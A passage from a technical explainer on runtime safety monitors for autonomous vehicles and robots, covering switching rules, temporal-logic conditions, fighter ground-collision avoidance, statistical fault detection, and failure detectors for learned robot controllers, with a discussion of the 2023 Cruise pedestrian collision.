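|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the main job, without full verification | A neural network plans and flies the route |
| Input manager | Checks incoming data before the other safety components use it | Compares the satellite position with other sensors |
| Safety monitor | Looks for misbehaviour and selects a response | Predicts whether the drone will descend too low |
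| Switch | Passes on commands from the selected source | Connects the network or the backup to the motors |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft in a safe state | Levels the wings and climbs |

The input manager, monitor, switch and recovery function must meet the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. If a wrong command could cause a fatal crash, these four components need the most rigorous development process. The complex function does not, so the manufacturer can improve the neural network later with fewer changes to the certification.

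The monitor can check the aircraft's behaviour, the complex function's commands, or both. Measuring the aircraft's height lets it detect an excessive descent from any cause, but only after the descent has begun. Checking commands can prevent the descent if the monitor can predict each command's effect.

The designer must also show that, in every condition where the complex function operates, at least one monitor can detect its misbehaviour and at least one recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. If the network can fly in winds of 15 metres a second but engineers have verified the recovery climb only up to 12, they must develop a better recovery function or prohibit flights in winds above 12.

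*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes switching from shielding, which rejects or modifies a single unsafe action and leaves the capable controller in charge. It suggests shielding for local violations and switching when the assumptions behind the capable controller no longer hold.

### When to switch

To derive a switching rule, let the safe set *S* contain every state within the limits, and let the recoverable set *R* contain the states from which the backup can keep the system inside *S* from then on. *R* is smaller than *S*. For example, an aircraft one metre above its minimum height and sinking fast is still in *S* but not in *R*, because no controller can keep it above the minimum.

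The monitor checks the system at intervals of *T*, and the backup needs up to a further time *d* to gain control. If the monitor lets the capable controller continue, the backup may therefore have no influence for *T* + *d*. The rule is:

**keep the capable controller only if the system is certain to stay in *S* for the next *T* + *d*, and to be in *R* throughout that time**

"Certain" means true for every command the capable controller could give and every disturbance the designer allows for. The rule works because each check covers the time until the next check can take effect. When a check fails, the previous one has already established that the system will still be in *R* when the backup gains control. The system must also start in a state that passes the check.

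Suppose a cargo plane must stay at least 100 metres above the ground and is descending at 10 metres a second. Its monitor checks every half second, and switching to the backup takes one second. In the worst case, the capable controller accelerates the descent at 2 m/s² during those 1.5 seconds, so the plane loses 17.25 metres and reaches a descent rate of 13 metres a second. The backup can slow the descent at 2 m/s², so it needs another 13²/(2 × 2), or 42.25 metres, to stop it. The plane loses 59.5 metres in total.

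| Height below which the monitor switches | Lowest height in the worst case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 140 m | 80.5 m | The plane breaks the limit by 19.5 metres |
| 159.5 m | 100 m | The plane just stays within the limit |
| 250 m | 190.5 m | The plane is safe, but the backup interrupts many harmless descents |

The 140-metre threshold is wrong because it relies on the capable controller to hold a steady descent, and the monitor exists for the times when that controller behaves incorrectly. The 250-metre threshold keeps the capable controller out of 90 metres of airspace where it could have worked safely.

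The calculation also depends on an accurate model of the vehicle. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. They reversed the capable controller's steering to simulate a fault and varied how far ahead the monitor predicted the robot's position. The table gives the largest deviation from the path.

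| Prediction time | Idealised simulation, random paths | Simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, circular path | Real robot, circular paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | not tested | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | not tested | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | not tested | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

In the idealised simulation, where the robot moved exactly as the model assumed, predicting one control step ahead was enough to keep it within the limit in all 4,000 runs. The real robot needed a prediction 15 times longer to stay within the limit in every configuration. The mathematical guarantee covered only the modelled motion, so the researchers had to find the extra margin by experiment. That margin also kept the robot out of the outer 32 centimetres it was allowed to use.

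A designer can recover some of this lost room by providing several backups, because the capable controller may then continue as long as any one of them could rescue the system. In the idealised simulation, the robot's average deviation at the moment of switching was 39 centimetres with one backup, 41 with the other, and 44 with both available.

### Writing the condition as a formula

A monitor needs its condition in a form that a computer can evaluate. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for conditions on measurements that change over time. It adds time limits to ordinary comparisons, using G for "at every moment" and F for "at some moment". If *h* is a drone's height in metres, the requirement to stay above 20 metres for five seconds is:

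**G[0,5] (*h* > 20)**

The logic can also give a robustness value, which shows by how much a condition holds or fails. A positive value means that it holds, and a negative value means that it fails. The value is calculated as follows:

- For *h* > 20, subtract 20 from the height.
- For "and" or "at every moment", take the smallest value.
- For "or" or "at some moment", take the largest value.
- For "not", reverse the sign.

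A second condition might require a drone that sinks below 26 metres to be back above 28 metres within two seconds. This is the same as requiring that, at every moment, the drone is either at 26 metres or higher, or will be above 28 within two seconds:

**G[0,5] (*h* ≥ 26 or F[0,2] (*h* > 28))**

The table evaluates both conditions for an invented flight with one height reading a second.

| Time | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s |
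|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 40 m | 33 m | 27 m | 23 m | 24 m | 30 m |
| Value for staying above 20 m | 20 | 13 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Value for recovering in time | 14 | 7 | 1 | 2 | at least 2 | at least 4 |

At 3 seconds, for example, the drone is 3 metres below 26, which gives −3. Over the next two seconds it reaches 30 metres, 2 metres above the required 28, which gives 2. The larger value counts, so the result is 2.

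The smallest value in each row gives the result for the whole flight. The drone stays above 20 metres with a robustness of 3, and meets the recovery condition with a robustness of only 1. That low value comes from the reading at 2 seconds. If the drone had been at 25 metres then, it would have had to climb above 28 by the fourth second, and it didn't. A pass-or-fail check would not have shown how close the flight came to breaking the condition.

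The robustness value also shows how large measurement errors can be before the result becomes uncertain. If every height reading is off by less than a metre, both conditions certainly hold. If readings are off by 2 metres, the recovery condition might have failed.

The backup may be unable to recover the drone even when the value is positive. If the drone is 3 metres above its limit and sinking at 4 metres a second, a backup that slows it by 2 m/s² needs 4 metres to stop the descent. The monitor also cannot yet determine at 3 seconds whether the drone will climb in time to meet the recovery condition. To decide when to switch, it therefore has to apply the formula to a predicted flight in which the backup takes over after the worst-case delay.

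Some conditions cannot be turned into useful formulas. Zheng and colleagues point out that a property may depend on a physical state that no sensor measures, or may take too long to evaluate. A formula for "keep clear of pedestrians" is reliable only if the car's perception software identifies pedestrians accurately.

### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses this method in F-16 and F-35 fighters. The capable but unverified controller is the pilot, who can lose consciousness in a hard turn or become too focused on a target to notice the ground. In *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, Weber (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into terrain.

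The system continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. It also takes the aircraft's performance into account, according to Defense One's *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), sponsored content that quotes the programme's manager. If the system predicts an imminent collision, it flies a recovery without waiting for the pilot, who can override it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes one such recovery, in which the system rolled an F-16 upright after its pilot lost consciousness during training.

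Fighter pilots often fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, so a system that took over too early would disrupt their missions and might be switched off. The developers therefore required the system first to do no harm, then not to impede the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the recovery starts "at the last instant". A pilot who is conscious and aware of the ground will normally have pulled up by then.

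A rough calculation shows how little time this leaves. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second in a 30-degree dive loses 125 metres of height every second. If it pulls up with an acceleration of 40 m/s², about four times gravity, it follows an arc with a radius of *v*²/*a*, or about 1,560 metres, and loses 209 metres before it is level. If it first has to spend a second rolling upright, it loses 334 metres in total. Starting the recovery two seconds earlier would add 250 metres of clearance, but the system would then take over in many dives that the pilot was about to pull out of.

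Because the recovery starts late, there is little room for error in the position or the map. An obstacle missing from the terrain database would not trigger a recovery, however close the aircraft came to it. Putting a priority on not impeding the pilot therefore means accepting that the system will fail to prevent some collisions.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page by one of the system's developers, credits the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. Both pages are undated, so the difference may only reflect when each was written. The counts are strong evidence that the system works in real emergencies, but they do not show how often it took over needlessly or failed to prevent a crash. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98% of these accidents,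 but about a dozen saves cannot confirm that rate.

### Giving the monitor more information

A simple monitor often intervenes needlessly because it has too little information about the situation. For example, a car's monitor might use lidar to detect solid objects ahead but cannot determine whether they are in the car's lane, so it brakes for a vehicle parked safely to one side.

The obvious remedy is to use lane information from the car's neural network, but safety standards normally keep unverified information out of the monitor. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) allows the monitor to use a neural network's output if that output and the function being monitored do not depend on each other. A monitor that guards against missed obstacles can therefore use lane detection. It cannot safely use an earlier processing step that also feeds the obstacle detector,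 because one fault there could mislead both the monitor and the detector.

In their design, the safety layer also sends the planner the constraint that a rejected action broke. The planner can then propose a new action, and the safety layer overrides the planner only if that action fails the check too.

Bansal and colleagues tested the lane information in a driving simulator, using a capable controller that they had modified so that it could not detect a parked obstacle. They ran each design ten times with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with it in the next lane.

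| Design | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Earlier design, no lane information | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The lane information removed most of the unnecessary stops without causing a collision. Ten runs are too few to show that collisions are rare, since even a design that crashed in a quarter of such runs would have about a 6% chance of completing all ten without a crash. The case for safety therefore depends on the mathematical proof, which assumes working sensors, correct lane detection and obstacles that don't move towards the car.

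When the obstacle was in its own lane, the car stopped safely but never completed the route, because the simulation ended when it stopped. The researchers tested replanning separately, in another simulator whose planner could accept constraints, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs. In those 29, the planner had begun to change lanes before the car reached the zone where the safety layer would have braked. The researchers have not yet tested both links together in one car.

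### Monitoring the mission as well as the vehicle

A vehicle can drive safely and still fail at its task. A delivery van might skip a required stop, enter a restricted zone or take a route it doesn't have enough fuel to complete. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes a monitor for such faults. Before the vehicle carries out a command, the monitor predicts several steps ahead and accepts the command only if the vehicle would stay safe and could still finish its mission. Otherwise, a backup slows the vehicle and keeps it in its lane.

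Tsai and Hariri inserted faulty mission commands into 108 simulated drives for each design.

| Design | Missions completed | Drives that entered a restricted zone | Average backup interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 31% | 0 |
| Simplex monitor for driving safety | 44% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Mission monitor, current state only | 44% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Mission monitor with prediction | 73% | 15% | 5.4 |

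The Simplex monitor detected none of the mission faults because it had no information about stops, zones or fuel. The monitor that checked only the current state detected many of them, but usually too late for the mission to recover. Predicting future states improved the results, though the benefit levelled off quickly. The success rate was 52% when looking one step ahead, 72% with four steps and 73% with eight.

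Prediction also led the monitor to reject some good commands. In drives without faults, it wrongly rejected 1% of commands when looking one step ahead, 8% at four steps and 11% at six, but only 2% at eight. This uneven pattern may be due to chance. The success rates reported for these drives are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests that there were very few drives.

The backup had intervened in all 30 failed drives that Tsai and Hariri analysed, but slowing down and staying in lane was too limited a response to complete the mission. In 24 of these drives, the vehicle also broke a driving-safety limit, often in dense traffic. A better detector alone would therefore have helped little.

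### When the monitor or backup fails

A monitor gives little protection against a fault that it shares with the capable controller. Suppose the controller issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one such command in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous command gets through once in a million hours. If just 5% of the dangerous commands come from a sensor fault that also misleads the monitor, one gets through about every 20,000 hours. The delivery drones cut their motors in mid-air because a faulty lidar indicated that they had landed, and a second program reading the same lidar could have made the same error.

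Sharing information has a similar effect in Synergistic Simplex. Let *f*₁ be the chance that a lane-detection fault makes the car's plan unsafe, *f*₂ the chance that an obstacle-detection fault does, and *f*₃ the chance that a lane-detection fault misleads the monitor. If both detectors fail together, Bansal and colleagues calculate the probability of an unsafe plan as:

***f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃**

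With invented values of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, this is about 51%, compared with 10% for the earlier design, whose monitor does not use lane information, and 91% without a monitor. In the test car, one neural network produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar, so both could plausibly fail together, which the safety proof does not cover.

The monitor can also fail without anyone noticing, because a failed monitor looks the same as a working one that has had no reason to intervene. If it fails once in 100,000 hours on average and engineers test it every 1,000 hours, it will be out of action about 0.5% of the time. Testing it before every ten-hour flight reduces that to 0.005%. The test has to include the switch and the backup, and it cannot rule out a later failure like that of the Goodwood aircraft's kill switch.

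The switch can hand over to the backup when it stops receiving the monitor's heartbeat. This protects the system if the monitor fails, but a loose connection could then stop a working car on a motorway.

Repeated switching is another hazard, as with the car that keeps handing over control in patchy fog. To prevent it, Jäger and colleagues return control only when the robot is well inside the recoverable set. A designer can also limit the number of handovers, for example by having an aircraft's backup keep control until landing after its third takeover.

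Multiple monitors can also issue conflicting commands. One might command a left turn to stay inside a geofence while another commands a right turn to avoid an aircraft. The draft ASTM standard required a clear order of priority and a single instruction to the switch, but left the method to the designer. Nagarajan and colleagues call for more research on such conflicts.

The hardest cases have no safe fallback. A car can usually brake to a stop, but stopping may be dangerous in a tunnel or on a level crossing. A drone that hovers as its fallback is safe only until its battery runs low, and a software agent that has deleted the only copy of a file cannot restore it. Once a system is outside the recoverable set, switching to the backup may reduce the harm but cannot guarantee safety.

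The monitor therefore has to check that the backup could bring the system to safety before the system commits to an action. Before a delivery drone crosses a lake, for example, the monitor can confirm that the backup could fly it to land from every point on the route, given the battery charge and wind expected there. If part of the route fails this test, the drone has to go around the lake or stay on the ground.

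## Unexpected behaviour and stalled progress in robots and vehicles

A backup controller takes over when a vehicle is about to break a limit that an engineer specified, but many faults break no such limit. For example, a worn wheel slips a little on every turn, or a robot arm closes its gripper beside a cup instead of around it. To detect such a fault, a monitor needs a model of normal operation and a rule for deciding when the system's behaviour no longer fits that model.

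### Comparing measurements with predictions

A residual is a sensor's measurement minus the value predicted by a model of the system. If a warehouse robot's wheels have turned far enough to carry it 10 cm, but its laser scanner shows that it moved 7 cm, the residual is −3 cm. A robot that is working normally also produces residuals, because sensors are noisy and models are approximate, but they scatter around zero.

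Several residuals together can locate a fault. Suppose a robot makes three separate estimates of its turning rate, one each from its wheels, laser scanner and gyroscope. If the scanner and gyroscope estimates match but the wheel estimate differs from both, the fault is probably in the wheels. The prediction used to check a sensor has to come from a source that does not share the sensor's fault.

Many robots and aircraft estimate their position with a Kalman filter. At each step, the filter predicts the next measurement, compares it with the actual one, and moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement. Engineers call the gap between the two the innovation. The filter also calculates how much the innovation should vary, so a monitor can test whether the latest one is too large:

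***d*² = νᵀ*V*⁻¹ν**

Here ν lists the innovations for all the measured quantities, and *V* is their expected covariance matrix. If the innovations are uncorrelated, *d*² is the result of dividing each one by its standard deviation, squaring it, and adding up the squares. When the model is right and the errors are normally distributed, *d*² follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per measured quantity. For two quantities, the chance that *d*² exceeds a threshold *c* in a healthy system is e^(−*c*/2).

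Suppose radio beacons place the robot 30 cm east and 10 cm north of its predicted position, and each innovation has a standard deviation of 10 cm. Then *d*² is 3² + 1², or 10. A healthy robot would exceed that value about once in 150 checks. If the alarm threshold is 13.8, which a healthy robot exceeds once in 1,000 checks, this reading would not trigger an alarm.

A false alarm rate of one in 1,000 checks is still far too high for a robot that makes ten checks a second, because it produces 36 false alarms an hour. To reduce this to one false alarm in 1,000 hours, the designer has to raise the threshold to 34.8. The alarm then sounds only when a single innovation reaches 5.9 standard deviations, or 59 cm.

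A slow fault is harder to detect because the filter adjusts its estimate to match the fault. Suppose the beacon position drifts by 1 cm at every check, and the filter corrects its estimate by a fifth of each innovation. The innovation settles at 5 cm, where each correction cancels the new drift. That is only half a standard deviation, so the test almost never raises an alarm, while the error in the position estimate grows by 6 metres a minute.

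### Adding up small deviations

The cumulative sum test can find this drift because it keeps a running total instead of testing each residual separately. Let *x* be the latest residual, measured in standard deviations, and let the total *S* start at zero:

***S* = max(0, *S* + *x* − *k*), with an alarm when *S* exceeds *h***

The allowance *k* brings the total back towards zero while the residuals only vary around their usual average. If that average rises by more than *k*, the total climbs. This total detects only upward shifts, so a second one, with the sign of *x* reversed, is used to detect downward shifts.

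For example, suppose *k* is 0.5 and *h* is 5, and a worn wheel produces residuals of 1.4, 0.6, 1.9, 0.2, 1.1, 1.5, 0.9 and 1.8. The running total is 0.9, 1.0, 2.4, 2.1, 2.7, 3.7, 4.1 and 5.4, so the alarm comes at the eighth residual. All eight residuals are below two standard deviations, so a test for single values above three would have missed them.

The table compares the average number of samples before each test raises an alarm.

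| Shift in the average residual | Cumulative sum, *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5 | Alarm on any value above 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | about 930 | 741 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 38 | 161 |
| 1 standard deviation | 10 | 44 |
| 2 standard deviations | 4 | 6 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.6 | 2 |

The cumulative sum takes an average of 10.38 samples to detect a shift of one standard deviation, according to SigmaXL, a maker of statistics software. It detects small shifts faster than the simple test and is less prone to false alarms, but the simple test is slightly faster for large shifts, so a monitor can sensibly run both.

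At ten samples a second, either test in the table would raise a false alarm every minute or two. To limit false alarms to one in 1,000 hours, *h* must be about 15.5, by a standard approximation. The cumulative sum still detects a shift of one standard deviation in about three seconds. A test on single values needs a threshold of 5.4 standard deviations to match that false alarm rate, and would take about six hours to detect the same shift.

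With these settings, the test takes about 28 seconds to detect the beacon drift of half a standard deviation, and by then the position is off by 2.8 metres. Designers usually set *k* to half the shift they want to detect, which here is 0.25. With that value and *h* at 29.5, the test detects the drift in about 12 seconds, and false alarms are just as rare.

A designer can also start the total at *h*/2 after a repair, in case the fault is still there. In SigmaXL's example with *h* at 5, this cuts the average detection time to 6.35 samples but raises the false alarm rate from one every 465 samples to one every 430, counting both directions.

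These figures assume that successive residuals are independent and that their average is zero when the robot is working properly. The cumulative sum detects small errors in the model as readily as small faults in the robot, so the total can climb until the alarm sounds if the robot moves onto carpet, where its wheels always slip slightly more than the model predicts.

### Checking whether a robot makes progress

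A robot can be stuck even when its residuals, the differences between expected and measured values, show no fault. If it stands still because its planner can't find a way round a pallet, its wheel sensors, laser scanner and position estimate all correctly show that it isn't moving. Detecting the problem requires a separate check on whether the robot is making progress.

Nav2 is the navigation package for ROS 2, a widely used open-source toolkit for robot software. By default, the simple progress checker in the Nav2 source code gives a robot 10 seconds to move more than 0.5 metres. The checker stores the robot's position and starts a countdown that works like a watchdog timer. Once the robot is more than 0.5 metres from that position, the checker stores the new position and restarts the countdown. If the countdown runs out first, navigation fails with an error.

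By default, Navigation2's progress checker requires a robot to move 50 cm within 10 seconds, an average of 5 cm a second. A forum post by ninamwa (2020), *Configuring the progress checker in Navigation2*, describes navigation failing because the user had set the robot's speed too low. A robot limited to 2 cm a second needs 25 seconds to cover that distance, so its operator has to allow more time or require less movement.

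A robot may also need to turn on the spot before it can drive on, so Nav2's *PoseProgressChecker* also counts a rotation of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) within the same 10 seconds as progress. This prevents false alarms during slow turns, but a robot that spins endlessly also passes the check.

Neither checker would detect a robot that keeps circling the same aisle, because both measure movement rather than progress towards the goal. A designer can add a monitor that records the shortest remaining route distance so far and raises an alarm if the robot has not improved on it for, say, 60 seconds. A circling robot stops improving on this record after its first lap. A robot taking a long detour around a blocked aisle would also trigger the alarm, so the monitor has to start a new record whenever the planner chooses a new route. It also needs a limit on the number of new routes, because constant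 replanning would keep resetting the record and prevent the alarm.

A robot waiting for a lift has a good reason for making no progress, so the designer can suspend the progress check while it waits. But if the lift has broken down, the robot will wait forever unless the waiting state has its own timeout.

### Late messages inside the robot

Progress checks rely on up-to-date positions from the rest of the robot's software. In ROS 2, programs exchange data on named channels called topics, and two settings help a receiving program notice when the data stops:

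- Deadline sets the longest acceptable gap between messages on a topic. If a camera should deliver an image every 100 milliseconds, a deadline of 150 milliseconds reveals a late one.
- Liveliness sets how long a sender may go without a sign that it is still active. ROS 2 calls this period the lease duration.

Liveliness has an automatic and a manual mode. In automatic mode, the communication software renews the sender's status by itself, so a camera program can still count as alive when its image loop has frozen. In manual mode, the program has to renew its own status. It should do so only after processing an image, so that each renewal shows progress, as with the thread counters used with a watchdog timer.

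Neither setting has a finite limit by default, so they give a robot no protection until they are configured. The sender's and receiver's settings must also be compatible. If a receiver requests a deadline of 100 milliseconds and the sender offers only 200, ROS 2 does not connect them. A camera that keeps sending the same image still meets both requirements, so the receiver also has to compare the images or their timestamps.

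### Failure detectors for learned controllers

Failures are harder to detect when a neural network controls a robot arm from camera images. Nobody has an equation for how a towel should move while the robot folds it, so the monitoring system has no simple prediction to subtract from the measurement. Researchers instead use a failure score calculated from the network's inputs, outputs or internal signals, and the system raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

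*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents Sentinel, an early monitor designed to catch both erratic and stalled behaviour. The controller it monitors plans several movements ahead and replans before it has carried them all out, so consecutive plans overlap. In a normal run, the overlapping parts mostly agree. Sentinel samples many possible plans at each step, measures how much each set differs from the previous one, and adds up the differences over the run.

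A robot that moves steadily but puts an object in the wrong place passes this consistency check. Sentinel therefore also asks a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to judge from video of the task whether the robot is making progress. One such model, GPT-4o, took an average of 14 seconds to answer. Agia and colleagues accept this delay because a stalled robot usually needs less urgent attention than an erratic one.

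They tested Sentinel on a real robot that pushed a chair, with ten successful and ten failed runs.

| Detector | Failures detected | Successful runs without an alarm | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency check | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9.8 seconds |
| Vision-language model | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 12.9 seconds |
| Both (Sentinel) | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9.6 seconds |

Ten detections out of ten are consistent with a true detection rate as low as about 74%. The simulations give clearer evidence for combining the two methods. When most of the failures were stalls, the consistency check alone found 44% of them and the combination found 93%, though the false alarm rate rose by seven percentage points.

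The alarm times in the table are measured from the start of the task. They are not detection delays, because the failure may have begun at any point before the alarm. Most later studies measure time the same way, so their figures show which detector is faster but not how long the robot operates after a failure begins.

### Setting the threshold from successful runs

Sentinel sets its threshold by conformal calibration, using runs in which the robot succeeded. Suppose an engineer records the highest score in each of 99 successful runs. If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100, so it has a 5% chance of being in the top five. Setting the threshold at the fifth-highest recorded score therefore limits false alarms to 5% of successful runs.

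Unlike the chi-square test, this calculation does not need a normal distribution or a correct model of the robot. It does need enough successful runs, because with *n* of them the lowest false alarm rate it can guarantee is 1/(*n* + 1). Agia and colleagues had only ten for the chair task, so the lowest rate they could guarantee was about 9%. The method gives no guarantee about missed detections, because it uses no failed runs.

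A single threshold for the whole run can delay the alarm. Sentinel's score only grows, and its threshold comes from the final totals of successful runs, so after an early failure the score may take a long time to reach the threshold. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, found that the consistency check usually raised its alarm only after a successful robot would have finished. Their detector, FAIL-Detect, uses a threshold that changes during the task to follow the typical scores of successful runs.

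FAIL-Detect also needs no examples of failure for training. In its best version, a neural network learns to convert camera and robot data from successful demonstrations into random noise centred on zero. Unfamiliar data is converted to points further from zero, and the squared distance is used as the score, much like *d*² for a Kalman filter. Calculating this score took about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for Sentinel's consistency check.

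Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks and on a two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raise no alarm. It was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Both figures average the results of the best-performing detection score in each test, so an operator who must choose one score in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

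### Detectors that read the controller's internal signals

A robot that follows spoken or written instructions can attempt tasks for which its failure detector was never calibrated. Its controller is often a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. FAIL-Detect's approach suits such a controller less well, because the robot may succeed at an unfamiliar task.

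*SAFE* (2025), by Gu and colleagues, describes a detector that reads the controller's internal signals. The researchers found that these signals looked similar in failed runs even when the tasks differed. They trained a small network on successful and failed runs of several tasks, then tested it on other tasks. The detector adds less than a millisecond to each step.

In simulation, the simpler version of SAFE gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one about 78% of the time on unfamiliar tasks, where guessing would give 50%. The best older method reached 74%. The researchers also tested SAFE on a real Franka arm, using 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks, and it again performed best. In two real failures shown in the paper, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper, so it did not prevent the failure.

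In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) try to raise the alarm earlier. One network scores the current camera image. A second predicts how the scene will change if the robot carries out its next planned movements, and scores that prediction before the robot moves. Either score can trigger the alarm, so the system is exposed to false alarms from both.

One comparison tests several detectors on the same simulated household tasks, using two controllers, OpenVLA and π₀. Alarm time is the fraction of the run completed when the detector raises an alarm, and a missed failure counts as 1.

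| Detector | OpenVLA, balanced accuracy | OpenVLA, alarm time | π₀, balanced accuracy | π₀, alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel's consistency check | not applicable | not applicable | 57.8% | 0.24 |
| FAIL-Detect's best score | 53.1% | 0.81 | 86.2% | 0.45 |
| SAFE, simpler version | 68.7% | 0.64 | 86.9% | 0.38 |
| ReAP | 77.0% | 0.33 | 86.5% | 0.40 |

The consistency check does not apply to OpenVLA because that controller plans one movement at a time, so there are no overlapping plans to compare. On π₀ the check raised the earliest alarms, but its balanced accuracy of 58% suggests that many were false. ReAP had a clear advantage over the other detectors in the table on OpenVLA, but it had no advantage on π₀. Another detector in the study, FIPER, was more accurate than ReAP on OpenVLA, at 80.8%, but its average alarm time was 0.81. An operator therefore has to test a detector on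 the controller it will monitor.

The most useful advance of 2026 is a statistical guarantee that covers both false alarms and missed failures. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) calibrate their detector, VLA-TuG, on failed runs as well as successful ones. Annotators marked the moment in each failed run when the robot made an obvious mistake or stopped making progress. The designer chooses a maximum false alarm rate and a minimum share of failures to detect before that moment. A statistical procedure then looks for thresholds that meet both requirements with high probability. If it finds none, the detector is not good enough for the job.

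Like SAFE, VLA-TuG reads the controller's internal signals, but it learns only from the part of each failed run before the mistake, so it learns to recognise a robot that is about to fail rather than one that already has. The experiments covered 228 simulated tasks and eight real ones. Under familiar conditions, VLA-TuG met both requirements in every trial with an accepted threshold, while older detectors met them in 57 to 71% of trials. VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp or a lack of progress, which can help in choosing a fallback.

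### When conditions differ from the calibration data

A conformal threshold limits false alarms only if new runs resemble the calibration runs. Xu and colleagues broke this assumption by starting the towel task with a crumpled towel and a blue spatula beside it, and the cleaning task with a towel of a new colour. With thresholds calibrated under ordinary conditions, most detectors did worse, and some marked nearly every run as a failure. Some successful runs were slow or jerky, so the alarms had some basis, but they would have stopped robots that were about to finish.

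Recalibrating on successful runs from the new conditions helped, but an operator can only do this once the robot has succeeded often enough in those conditions, which takes longer if it fails often. In simulation, by contrast, the original thresholds still worked after the researchers moved the camera by 10 cm during the task.

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE on a real robot arm with clutter, new objects and different lighting. With the π₀ controller, SAFE had an F1 score, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are correct, of 0.41. A detector that called every run a failure would have scored 0.73. Constant alarms score well here because more than half of the runs failed, but the comparison still shows how poorly the original calibration carried over.

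To remedy this, they train and calibrate the detector on runs deliberately altered with distracting objects and reworded instructions. This raised the F1 score to 0.54 with π₀, and from 0.75 to 0.81 with a second controller. The remaining gap with π₀ suggests that altered runs help only to the extent that they resemble the changes the robot later encounters.

VLA-TuG also lost part of its guarantee on unfamiliar tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues report that the limit on false alarms held in 40 to 86% of trials with an accepted threshold, depending on the setting, compared with at most 21% for older detectors. This is a large improvement, but the limit may still fail in more than half of trials. That is not enough to protect a person standing next to the arm, so the robot still needs fixed limits on its force and speed.

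Operators can at least check whether the false alarm limit still holds at a new site. If the threshold allows alarms in 5% of successful runs, the chance of six or more alarms in the first 20 successful runs is only about 1 in 3,000. An operator who sees that many should recalibrate the threshold.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Harm can also result when a system detects an unexpected event but misidentifies it. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated the technical causes, found that the car had correctly detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

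The car then lost track of her. Carrier Management (2024), citing Exponent's findings, reports that most of her body was outside the view of the car's lidar and that its left wheel ran over her before it stopped. Its software classified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over instead of staying where it was. Cruise said the car moved forward about 20 feet, dragging her with it.

The car had some evidence that contradicted this classification. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera from the impact until the final stop, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them, according to Electrek (2024). Her sudden disappearance was also a discrepancy, because the car had been tracking her at close range and no sensor had shown her moving away. A monitor could treat a tracked person as still present until a sensor shows that the space is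 clear.

When the diagnosis is uncertain, a designer should choose a fallback by comparing the harm it could cause under each plausible explanation, instead of acting on the most likely one. Suppose the software estimates a 95% chance of a side collision and a 5% chance that a person is under the car. Pulling over is the better response to a side collision because it clears the lane. But it could severely injure a person under the car, while stopping in place after a side collision would only block the lane.

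Cruise also had a remote assistance team, but Fortune (2024) reports that a later investigation could not establish exactly what the team saw that evening. An operator that relies on remote staff to catch such errors needs to record what their screens display as well as what the car's sensors measure.

### The Waymo stoppages of December 2025

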